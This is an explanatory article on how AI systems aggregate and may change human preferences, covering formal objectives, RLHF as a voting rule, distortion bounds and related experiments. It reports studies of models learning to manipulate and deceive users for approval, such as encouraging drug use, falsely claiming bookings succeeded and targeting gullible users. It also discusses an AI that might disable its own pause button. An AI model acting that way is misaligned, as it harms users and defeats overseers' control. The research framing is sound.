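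Kosoy agreed that advocates weren't a satisfactory answer and suggested several alternatives. A less powerful AI might help build perfect lie detectors, or scan people's minds so that the main AI could inspect them. She wasn't sure that a lie detector could catch people who deceive themselves, and it would pass Alice if she had sincerely come to hate compromise. The AI could also start with assumptions about what humans typically value and use them to reject the most blatant lies. This would make it less likely to believe Alice if she claimed that C is worth 0, but also less likely to believe someone whose preferences really are unusual.

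Kosoy's remaining suggestion was for the AI to learn only from data older than itself, so that people could not tailor the data to its incentives. The AI would then ignore both Alice's lie and her change of heart, as long as they came after the cut-off. Kosoy doubted that old data would contain enough information. The AI would also hold people to preferences they had since abandoned for good reasons, and anyone who expected the AI could have started changing their preferences before the cut-off.

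## An AI that changes the preferences it is meant to satisfy

An AI can change what people want, just as people can change their own preferences to influence an AI. The AI may have a reason to change people's preferences if its objective counts their future ones. Replacing a wish that is hard or impossible to satisfy with an easier one could score higher than trying to satisfy the original.

### Satisfying a wish or replacing it

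Suppose Bob wants to play the violin well. The AI can arrange lessons, or it can gradually persuade him that he would rather watch short videos, which it can supply without end.

| What the AI does | Score by Bob's present preferences | Score by the changed preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Arranges lessons | 6 | 3 |
| Makes him prefer videos | 2 | 10 |

An AI that maximises Bob's present preferences arranges the lessons, because he scores them at 6 and the videos at 2. An AI that maximises the preferences he will have afterwards changes him to prefer videos, because he would then score the result at 10. If he took lessons instead, his preferences would stay the same and he would still score the result at 6. An AI that adds the scores of the earlier and the later Bob gets 6 + 6 = 12 for the lessons and 2 + 10 = 12 for the videos, so any extra weight on the later Bob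 would make it choose the videos.

Compared with doing nothing, Bob at first endorses the lessons but not the videos. He would still endorse the lessons after taking them. But if the AI has changed his preferences, he endorses the videos, and more strongly than he would have endorsed the lessons.

An AI that infers Bob's preferences correctly, both before and after they change, can still be the one changing them. Bob now really does love the videos, so he would approve whether or not the AI had served him well, and his approval is no longer evidence that it did. To know whether it did, we would have to know what he wanted before and why he stopped wanting it.

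Comparing 6 with 10 also assumes a common scale for Bob's old and new preferences, which is as hard to justify as a common scale for Bob and Alice. If we rescale each set of preferences to run from 0 to 1 over these three options, the lessons score 1 by his old preferences and the videos score 1 by his new ones, so the AI gains nothing by changing him.

With several people, the AI can still gain by changing their preferences. In the cake example, splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 0.67 each on this scale. If the AI could make Bob want most of all to see Alice eat the whole cake, both would be at 1. People who agree are easier to satisfy, so an AI that maximises a weighted sum of their later satisfaction has an incentive to make them agree. The AI changes Bob because his later satisfaction counts, so his positive weight doesn't protect him from this.

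### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in a general form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in steps and collects a reward at each one. Normally the reward function is fixed. In their version it depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The AI maximises

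$$E\big[\,r_\theta(0)+r_\theta(1)+\dots+r_\theta(H-1)\,\big]$$

where r_θ(t) is the reward that a person in state θ would give to what happens at step t, and H is the number of steps. The designer has to decide which θ judges each step. It could be the person's state at the start (θ₀), at that step (θ_t) or at the end (θ_H).

In one example, an AI can show a man conspiracy theories. He scores this at −100 at first, but at 100 each time once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by the preferences he has at that step, the AI loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, so converting him increases the total when there are more than two steps. Never showing him the theories is best by his original preferences, while always showing them is best by his new ones, so no policy is best by both.

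We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the change is bad. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads therapy at first and later values it, and many people would want the AI to offer it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in an example, but not its mathematics, can make the same influence look desirable.

They compare eight objectives:

| Preferences that judge the outcome | Unwanted influence | Legitimate change |
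| --- | --- | --- |
| Those the person has at each step | Pays if enough time follows | Allowed |
| Those the person has at the end | Can pay even in a single step | Allowed |
| Those the person had at the start | Can pay if it serves an old goal | Often blocked |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Can pay if it serves one of those goals | No credit for improving on that course |
| Those at each step, but the AI must leave their course unaltered | Ruled out | Ruled out if the AI causes it |
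| Those at the next step only | Can pay if the harm comes later | Missed if the benefit comes later |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Can still lead people away from that set | Depends on the set |
| Every set the person could come to have | Allowed only if none of them prefers inaction | Often blocked |

The seventh objective includes proposals to follow idealised preferences.

An AI that considers only the next few steps can't plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it also overlooks slow damage. Clickbait gets more clicks now but erodes users' trust in the website later, so a short-sighted recommender system will choose it even where a far-sighted one might not. But Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that a far-sighted AI will change someone's preferences whenever this raises the average reward per step above the best it could achieve otherwise. This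 result applies when each step is judged by the preferences the person has at that step.

The analysis assumes that the AI knows people's preferences and how its actions will change them. Even under this assumption, each of the eight objectives either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

### What models learn from approval

Developers don't yet train AIs to maximise people's later preferences, but some models learn from users' approval, which creates a similar incentive. An answer that gets approval earns a reward whether it helped, flattered or misled the user.

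Early experiments showed that better answers do not always get more human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training with an imperfect reward led models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. A model rewarded only for correct answers or working programs was correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. Before training, the model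 behaved well in nearly all these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

The therapy chatbot learned to do this even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded the behaviour. It identified those users by clues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible, and gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Williams and colleagues also tried having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

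Most of this is flattery or deceit, which doesn't change what the user wants. The closest case to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the model more highly, so the model learned not to mention the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, but argue that their results still matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers.

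More recently, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the model can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were to blame in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of these posts.

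The original model told 34 per cent of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, but each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model still distinguished the two groups of posters as well as before, but it took everyone's side more readily. Asking the model to be honest gave people at fault almost no protection. Across the runs with validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who didn't.

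When Zhang and colleagues gave the model information during training about what each user wanted, it largely limited its flattery to users who wanted it. It sided with those users at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. So this information changed whom the model flattered but didn't make its verdicts more accurate.

These experiments used simulated users. The best evidence on real users comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). *Who's in Charge?* used a classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

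They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion were rated positively more often than average, as were those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and regretted it. People can give an AI a low rating for influence they notice, but someone it has led to believe in a conspiracy may rate it highly. We can't tell from these data how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

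People's preferences do not explain all of this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human judgments of AI answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margins were often largest where the user was right. Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

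Other studies have found that talking to an AI can change people's values and preferences. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), conversations of ten minutes or less moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, but the effect was temporary. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgments that lasted at least two weeks. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. An AI that maximised the satisfaction of people's later preferences would therefore have some means of changing those preferences, though these studies didn't test whether rewarding a model would teach it to do so.

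### Freezing preferences at one date

The simplest remedy is to judge every outcome by what people want on a fixed date. Bob then gets his violin lessons, and the AI gains nothing by making him easier to please.

But if Bob loses interest in the violin at forty, the AI will keep arranging lessons. It may also try to stop him from losing interest, because he will practise more if he still loves the violin. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Updating the frozen preferences every few years might not help, because if the AI has kept Bob from changing his mind, he will report the same preferences as before.

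Freezing doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave preferences alone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that optimises for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although every further step scores −10 by his new preferences.

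*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if their later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, but perhaps not if the person has stopped weighing all the information in front of them. To apply this, an AI would have to know why the person's preferences changed as well as what they now want.

### Requiring approval before and after

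An AI could instead act only if Bob endorses the result under both his present preferences and the ones he ends up with. This rule allows the lessons but not the videos, which he presently ranks below the baseline.

The AI might still have a reason to change Bob. If the present Bob scored the videos at 5 instead of 2, both he and the changed Bob would prefer them to nothing. Their combined scores would then be 15 for the videos and 12 for the lessons, so an AI that maximised the combined score would change him, even though the present Bob would rather have the lessons.

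The last of the eight objectives is stricter. It requires an action to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, including sets the action wouldn't produce. Even the lessons fail this test, because a Bob who preferred videos would score them at 3, below the 4 for doing nothing, so the AI can only leave him alone. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more capable, since it could turn Bob into more kinds of person and one of them is likely to object. The fanatic and the heretic caused the same difficulty among billions of people, except that here the conflicting preferences are all ones Bob could come to have.

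### Limiting influence

Another option is to let the AI maximise later preferences but penalise it for changing them. A penalty of more than 4 points would make the lessons score higher than the videos. But if the videos scored 100 by Bob's new preferences, a penalty of about that size would not stop the AI from changing his preferences.

A fixed limit avoids this. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one of the form

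$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

Here d is the distance between Bob's expected preferences under the AI's policy π and what they would be under a baseline policy π₀, and B is the total influence allowed. A further limit applies to the distance at each step. Separate rules require that Bob, at the end, approve of the course of events, that the AI not worsen factual errors behind his preferences, and that it keep his options open when it is unsure what he wants. The video-loving Bob would approve at the end, so without the limit on influence, the approval rule wouldn't protect the original Bob.

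The limit treats good and bad changes alike. It also counts a lasting change again at every step, so a lifelong love of music uses up more of the allowance than an equally strong obsession that passes in a month. Because the limit compares expected preferences, an AI equally likely to push Bob towards either of two opposite extremes might not use up any of the allowance.

Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline and the limits depend on value judgments. For an AI tutor, the right comparison might be a human teacher rather than no teaching. For someone with an addiction, the preferences they would have without help are a poor standard.

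### Maximising power instead of utility

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want the AI to ignore what people actually want and to increase their ability to get whatever they might want. They measure a person's power in situation s as

$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where V(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and ζ is above 1 so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has a power of 1, and someone with an even chance of achieving any of four has a power of 0.

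The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours people who have little of it. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham choose, no increase in the power of someone who already has at least 1 can make up for reducing another person's power from 1 to 0. Since V is a probability, the measure also avoids having to find a common unit for people's utilities.

If Bob can have either lessons or videos, his power is the same whichever he prefers, so the AI gains nothing by changing his preference. Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without learning what the goal was.

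They also list behaviour people might not want. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will act if this helped them achieve more. It might disable a button that destroys it, or even one that pauses it, if it judged itself useful enough.

Power can also increase while people get less of what they want. Suppose the AI can offer Bob a choice of two activities that includes violin lessons, or a choice of three that doesn't. The choice of three gives him more power, about 1.6 instead of 1, so the AI offers him that. If Bob cares only about the violin, he is no better off than if the AI had offered him nothing.

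## How current training methods aggregate preferences

In RLHF, developers of language models fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, rather than starting with anyone's utility function. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), so that the scores predict those choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). A lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 5 points means 99.3 per cent. The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

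This procedure fits one set of scores to everyone's choices without assigning explicit weights to people. The scores describe what everyone wants if people agree, but if they disagree, fitting the scores works as a voting rule.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

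| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a random alternative. B has the highest Borda score, although most people prefer A to B.

Halpern sets out a short proof that the reward model ranks answers by this score if it has unlimited comparisons and can give every answer any score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Training minimises the average, over random pairs of answers, of

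$$-P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the average chance of winning that the reward model predicts for y, and it is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. So an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

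In the example, the best fit puts B about 0.31 points above A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. Training can then magnify this lead. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k·r), where r is the answer's reward and k is larger when the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker. If k is 10, this multiplies the odds of B relative to A by about 21.

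Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable. B does well because nobody ranks it last. The result can be a sensible compromise, but critics complain that Borda favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

Some developers treat disagreement as noise and keep only the majority's choice for each pair. This changes the voting rule, because the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, also follows the Borda count.

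### What comparisons leave out

Suppose there are two answers, and that out of 100 people, 60 prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 40 prefer B by 5. Choosing A gives its supporters 60 units in total and choosing B gives its supporters 200, so an equally weighted sum favours B. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, regardless of how strongly B's supporters prefer it.

How consistently people choose can be evidence of how much they care. If each person chooses randomly according to the Bradley–Terry model, A's supporters pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while B's supporters almost never pick A. A now wins 44 per cent of comparisons, so B wins the vote and also has the higher sum of utilities.

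A different population can produce the same figure. Suppose a fifth of people prefer A by 10 units and everyone else prefers B by 0.84. A again wins 44 per cent of comparisons, but A now has the higher total utility. Someone who sees only the comparison results can't tell which population produced them.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, for any method of learning from comparisons, there are two people whose average utilities it gets wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with only two answers and unlimited comparisons. Comparisons also don't show whether people disagree at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when split votes reflect lasting differences between people and when they result from forcing people to choose. A 60–40 split could mean that 20 per cent prefer A and the other 80 per cent have no preference and pick at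 random.

So collecting more comparisons of this kind isn't enough to infer people's utilities accurately, even if everyone answers honestly. More data make the win rates more precise, but populations with opposite interests can produce the same win rates.

Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Suppose two styles of answer each win half of the time. People might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer one style and half the other. One comparison per person gives the same result in both cases. If we ask each person about two similar pairs, people with strong preferences will choose the same style both times, while indifferent people will do so only half of the time.

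According to Halpern, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population, if people's utilities depend simply enough on an answer's features. A developer could then maximise the sum of utilities, the Nash product or something else. In a related model, asking people to pick the best of three answers gives almost complete information. An and Du also describe research on DPO that recommends richer questions, because choices between two answers can fail to distinguish groups with different preferences. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

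These methods still have to make an assumption about the unit of utility. The Bradley–Terry model measures the strength of a preference by how consistently someone acts on it. If Bob reads every answer carefully and Alice labels in a hurry, the model will treat his preferences as stronger than hers. Assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy is therefore a kind of normalisation, and it needs as much justification as scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1.

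### Near-copies

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers are in the data. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. A also moves into first place if we keep C and add three near-copies of A, each of which beats A half of the time. A then wins 54 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins 52 per cent. Nobody's preferences have changed, but more of B's comparisons are now with A-like answers, which usually beat it.

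Language models often express the same idea in slightly different words, so they produce many near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-copies using answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward at first, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data.

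To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give each answer less weight when the data contain many similar ones. They represent answers as points in a space and set an answer's weight to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. Two near-copies then split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. They prove that adding a sufficiently close copy hardly changes the rewards under this method, and in the Paris test the rewards stayed roughly the same.

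The developer still has to decide what counts as similar. A measure that groups answers by topic will give different weights from one that groups them by tone. The test also used a single prompt and simulated people, so it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

### When everyone's preference loses

If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, A always has the higher Borda score, because anyone who prefers B to some third answer must also prefer A to it. But this guarantee assumes that the reward model can give any score to any answer. A real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the answers, so that it can score answers nobody has compared.

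Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the guarantee can then fail. For example, suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up only two features, how detailed it is and how friendly it is, with whatever multipliers fit best. A majority of people want detail and friendliness equally. The rest want less detail and don't care about friendliness. Both groups compare three answers.

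| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Majority's ranking | Minority's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The same majority wins every comparison, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. Going from short to medium adds one unit of detail and one of friendliness, while going from medium to long adds only one unit of detail. These steps can raise the reward equally only if friendliness has zero weight, so the reward model rewards detail alone.

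We can add a close copy of each answer to the data. The copy of the short answer has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more friendliness. The majority prefers this copy to the original because it gains more in friendliness than it loses in detail, and the minority prefers it because it has less detail. Yet the reward model gives it a lower score than the original. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they hardly change the fit, so the mistake remains.

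Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with every fitting method in a broad class that includes the standard one. These methods can also fail to reproduce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair of options. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule for linear reward models that avoids both failures, but using it would mean replacing the standard fitting method.

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem entirely. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) finds similar failures when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and a suitable limit on its parameters. But the examples are tailored to the reward model and grow as it becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree 10, the example has 112 answers. The results show that failures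 are possible, but not that they are common in large reward models.

Large groups rarely agree completely, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles that guide a model's training, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A reward model that violates unanimity could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model satisfies unanimity if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Real data won't match this exactly, but a developer might get closer by choosing which answers to compare.

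### How much utility can be lost

Even if comparisons can't identify the best answer, they might still lead to a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\text{worst case of}\ \frac{\text{highest average utility the method could have achieved}}{\text{average utility it does achieve}}$$

A distortion of 3 means that people might get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

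Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that comparisons are unlimited. They also assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a number β that is the same for everyone. A higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time. They consider one prompt at a time and ignore the difficulty of applying what the model learns to new prompts.

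If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, imagine that 9 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 91 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.04. The majority cares so little that it chooses almost at random, which balances the minority's consistent choices. Every answer then beats every other about half of the time. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for each of the others, but nothing in the win rates distinguishes it. If there are many answers, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

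Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about β for large β. This distortion never exceeds the square of the bound above, so it is at most about 6.4 when β is 5. Nash learning from human feedback does better. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. If one answer beats every other, the policy gives that answer, but if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it mixes the three. The distortion of Nash learning equals the lower bound for methods that use one comparison per person, so no such method can guarantee a better result.

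Unlike the voting rule that let 51 per cent of people persecute the other 49 per cent for a tiny gain, always choosing an answer that beats every other protects the minority here, because people's choices are partly random. If persecution raises the utility of each member of the majority by only 0.001 and reduces that of each member of the minority by 1, the majority will choose almost at random, while the minority will almost always reject persecution. With β = 5, persecution wins only about 26 per cent of comparisons. If people always picked the option they preferred, however slightly, it would win 51 per cent and the method would select it. Choices become less random as β grows, so the guarantee weakens.

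The penalty for moving away from the original model can make RLHF much worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one person in a thousand values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often than a does because the few people who prefer b almost always choose it over c. If c appears in the data thousands of times as often as a or b, the reward model's scores for a and b depend almost entirely on their comparisons with c, so it ranks b above a.

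This matters only if the language model can't answer c. Suppose the original model almost never gives that answer, and the penalty stops training from making it common. After RLHF, the model then mostly answers b, although a has about 100 times b's average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses like this can grow exponentially with β, and can have no limit if certain pairs of answers appear together more often than others. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee with the same penalty.

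Their example depends on comparison data that differ greatly from the original model's answers. A 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. It examines RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the rewards can be. In one representative case, the distortion of clipped RLHF grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the original model. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. With no mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

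The reply makes standard training look much better, provided developers clip rewards and collect comparisons of answers the model might give. But distortion measures average utility, which isn't the same as endorsement. In the example with the special answer, the choice with the higher average is worth nothing to 91 per cent of people, who would endorse it only if their baseline were even worse.

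### Giving some groups more weight

Averages can also hide which groups a model serves badly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one with an 80 per cent chance of preferring option A and the other with a 20 per cent chance. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but correctly predicts that half of the whole population prefers A.

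Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use explicit weights to decide whose preferences a developer should spend money on learning. An AI first guesses how each person would compare pairs of answers. The developer can then replace some of these guesses with the person's real choices, but can't afford to replace them all. Let U_i be the accuracy of the final labels for person i, where 1 is perfect. The method chooses which labels to buy by maximising

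$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

With ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum. A lower ρ gives more priority to people whose preferences the AI guesses badly. In the main experiments with group priorities, Ding and colleagues set ρ to −5 and gave members of a chosen group twice the weight of everyone else. With ρ at −5, a small improvement for someone with an accuracy of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone with an accuracy of 0.9, which is a bigger advantage than belonging to the chosen group.

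The experiments tested the method on four collections of simulated people, with a random tenth of each as the chosen group, and trained a small Qwen model on the resulting labels. Using real labels for 20 per cent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average prediction accuracy between training on guesses alone and training on real labels alone. The model also became better at predicting the preferences of simulated people outside the training data.

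Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group below an acceptable minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. If all the minimums can be met, there is always a set of positive weights for which an allocation that maximises the weighted average meets them. The developer still has to find those weights, as with the weights that leave everyone above the baseline.

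"Utility" here means the accuracy of the labels, not how much someone likes the outcome. The model also learns separate preferences for each person, so it never has to choose one answer for people who disagree. These weights can ensure that an AI learns a minority's preferences, but they don't determine what happens when those preferences conflict with everyone else's.

### If the AI already knew the utilities

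An AI that knew everyone's utility function could add up the utilities without asking anyone to compare answers. With positive weights, its choices would be Pareto-optimal, so it would never choose an answer if everyone preferred another available one. Adding near-copies of an answer wouldn't change any answer's total, unless the AI normalised people's utilities over the available answers. The problems of reward models therefore mainly give us reason to doubt that current training could produce such an AI, but they don't show that it would choose badly if it existed.

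However, better information wouldn't always lead more people to endorse the result. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40 per cent prefer B by 5. If people would have A without the AI, a system that counts votes keeps A and leaves nobody worse off. An AI that knows everyone's utilities and weights them equally switches to B, which makes 60 per cent of people worse off than they would be without it.

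## Whether people who get what they prefer endorse how it was decided

People can end up better off than under the baseline and still object to how the AI decided. Bob might think that the AI should have shared the gains more equally, or that nobody had the right to set the weights without asking him. We can learn something about the first complaint by asking people which compromises they find best.

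### Which compromise people choose

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted their views on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would save two of the groups $101 per medical visit and the other group $1, while another would save every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger Nash product, which is the groups' gains multiplied together (132,651 against 10,201). The third proposal was worse on both measures. Other scenarios involved shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives.

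Participants had to pick the "best compromise". The four conditions, with 102 participants each, differed in whether people saw charts as well as the numbers. Where the Nash product and the sum favoured different options, the product's option received more answers in every condition. Without charts, it received 116 of 216 answers and the sum's option received 37. With charts, it received between 145 and 165, against 24 to 38 for the sum's option. One chart showed the sum as an area, which should have helped the sum, but people who saw it still favoured the product more strongly than people who saw no charts.

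The answers without charts are weaker evidence, because many people seem to have struggled with the bare numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people chose it in only 56 of 132 answers without charts, compared with between 85 and 100 with charts.

A simple taste for equality doesn't fully explain the result. Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum minus a penalty for inequality. Across the many penalty sizes they tried, more people sided with the product whenever the two rules gave different answers. The product also did better than a rule based only on the worst-off group.

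But someone who believes in adding up utilities could have given the same answers. Maximising the product of people's gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The study counted every dollar equally, while a participant might think the first dollar saved matters more to a group than the hundredth. That participant could choose $51 for everyone because it produces the most total utility. So the results are good evidence that people dislike adding up dollars or days, but much weaker evidence that they would dislike adding up utilities.

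The participants were also judging for imaginary groups. Every proposal gave every group at least a small gain, so all three groups would have endorsed any proposal over no change. The two groups that would save $50 less per visit under the equal proposal might not call it the best compromise. The word "compromise" may also have steered participants towards equal shares.

The choice of rule often makes no difference. When Moore and colleagues generated scenarios with random amounts, maximising the sum and maximising the product led to different choices in about 17 per cent of them. The figure was about 15 per cent for a large collection of moral dilemmas, but less than 1 per cent for cases from a well-known experiment on self-driving cars.

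### Who gets to choose the rule

People who ask a chatbot to pick a restaurant for two may not realise that it needs a rule for combining their preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what language models do in this situation. In one case, the user rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the other person rated them at 9 and 4. Option C has the higher total (10 against 8), but the less satisfied person's rating is higher under option D (4 against 1).

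Du gave 1,200 such conflicts to each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Half the conflicts used invented ratings and half used real film ratings. When the user didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models settled between 93 and 98 per cent of the conflicts themselves. When the user told them not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, they made a recommendation only once in 3,600 attempts. In the other attempts, they nearly always explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the user let the model choose the rule, it always made a recommendation.

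When both people had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, even when the user had kept control of the rule. This shows that the models weren't simply refusing to help.

When left to decide, the models didn't always recommend the option with the highest total. The table shows how often each one did. Nearly all the other recommendations were the option with the highest minimum rating.

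| Model | Invented ratings, rule not mentioned | Invented ratings, model may choose | Film ratings, rule not mentioned | Film ratings, model may choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

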